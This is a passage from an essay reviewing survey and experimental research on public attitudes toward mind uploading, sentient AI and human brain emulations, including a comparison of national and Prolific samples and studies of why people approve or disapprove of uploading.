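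The supplement also contained two questions about uploading. One was whether respondents supported the future use of advanced technology to upload human minds. The other began with arguments from both sides: supporters expect uploaded people to live longer, use fewer resources and be more intelligent, while opponents fear that they would no longer be truly human and would neglect the real world. Pauketat and colleagues report general opposition to uploading. Both questions are worded as if uploading works, and neither mentions what happens to the original brain. Respondents could oppose uploading because they think it kills people, is unnatural or is something only the rich could afford.

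The newest round dates from November and December 2024. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares a national sample with one recruited through Prolific, a website many psychologists use to find participants.

| | National sample (1,099 people) | Prolific sample (1,510 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Believe sentient AIs already exist | 17% | 11% |
| Believe sentient AIs are possible | 35% | 41% |
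| Support a ban on developing sentient AI | 66% | 57% |
| Average moral concern for AIs | 2.94 | 2.51 |

Prolific users were more likely than the national sample to think that an AI could be sentient, yet they felt less concern for AIs. Believing that a machine could have experiences is evidently a separate attitude from caring what happens to it. Differences in age, income, politics and similar factors explained only about 4% of the gap in concern, so researchers who recruit through Prolific can't easily correct for it. In the national sample, 40% were unsure whether a sentient AI was possible.

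In the national samples, support for a ban rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. This support is consistent with concern for digital brains, because a person can think that nobody should have started Ana's emulation and also that nobody should hurt it now that it is running.

### Why people approve or disapprove

In 2018 Michael Laakasuo and colleagues published experiments in which people read about a scientist who transfers his mind to a computer, and then judged his action. People who were easily disgusted by sexual matters, or who valued purity highly, were more likely to condemn him, while those who knew a lot of science fiction were more likely to approve. Later work linked approval to fear of death and to Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends.

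Religious belief, by contrast, may reduce approval of uploading. In another study of 1,007 people, those least likely to approve both believed in a soul or an afterlife and felt strongly that their own existence mattered. Participants answered only once, so the study can't show that these beliefs caused the disapproval.

Only some of these influences are relevant to the question. If people have souls that a scanner cannot copy, uploading is death, so a believer who condemns it may be reasoning well from her beliefs. But sexual disgust has no bearing on whether an emulation survives or suffers, so its effect is a reason to be wary of treating public approval or disapproval as a considered judgement about minds.

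Unlike the other surveys, these experiments measured whether people think it is right to upload oneself. Someone could believe that the scientist died and still approve of his choice because he was free to take the risk.

### What opinion is evidence of

The philosophers' answers are good evidence that existing arguments have not settled whether uploading is survival, but 27% support for that view doesn't make it 27% likely. Nobody has ever seen a human emulation, so no group has a record of being right about them, as doctors can have when they predict how long patients will live.

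Even so, the disagreement matters for decisions such as whether to give an emulation a virtual painkiller. That decision depends on the probability that the emulation can suffer, and a probability very close to zero or one is hard to justify when informed people disagree this much about minds and machines.

Surveys are more useful for predicting how people might treat emulations, because legislators and companies respond to voters and customers. The US public seems ready to protect artificial minds that can suffer, but would prefer that nobody create them. Such attitudes could change quickly once emulations existed. A woman who gives a middling score to "exact digital copies of human brains" might answer differently if the copy were of her mother and they spoke every week.

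None of these researchers asked whether an emulation would have emotions. The closest question, in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, was whether "the average digital simulation" has emotions, and the mean answer was 3.22 on a scale from 0 to 10. An average digital simulation could be a weather forecast or a character in a game, so we can infer little from the low score about how people view emulated brains. The neuroscientists considered only whether an emulation would reproduce an animal's memory.

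A better survey could describe Ana's emulation running from the virtual dog and ask separately whether it is afraid, whether the fear feels like anything, whether the fear is Ana's, and whether an operator may remove it without asking. Half the respondents could read that the emulation has a simulated heart, and the other half could read that it has no body. Comparing the two groups' answers would show whether people share James's view that fear without a body is hardly fear.
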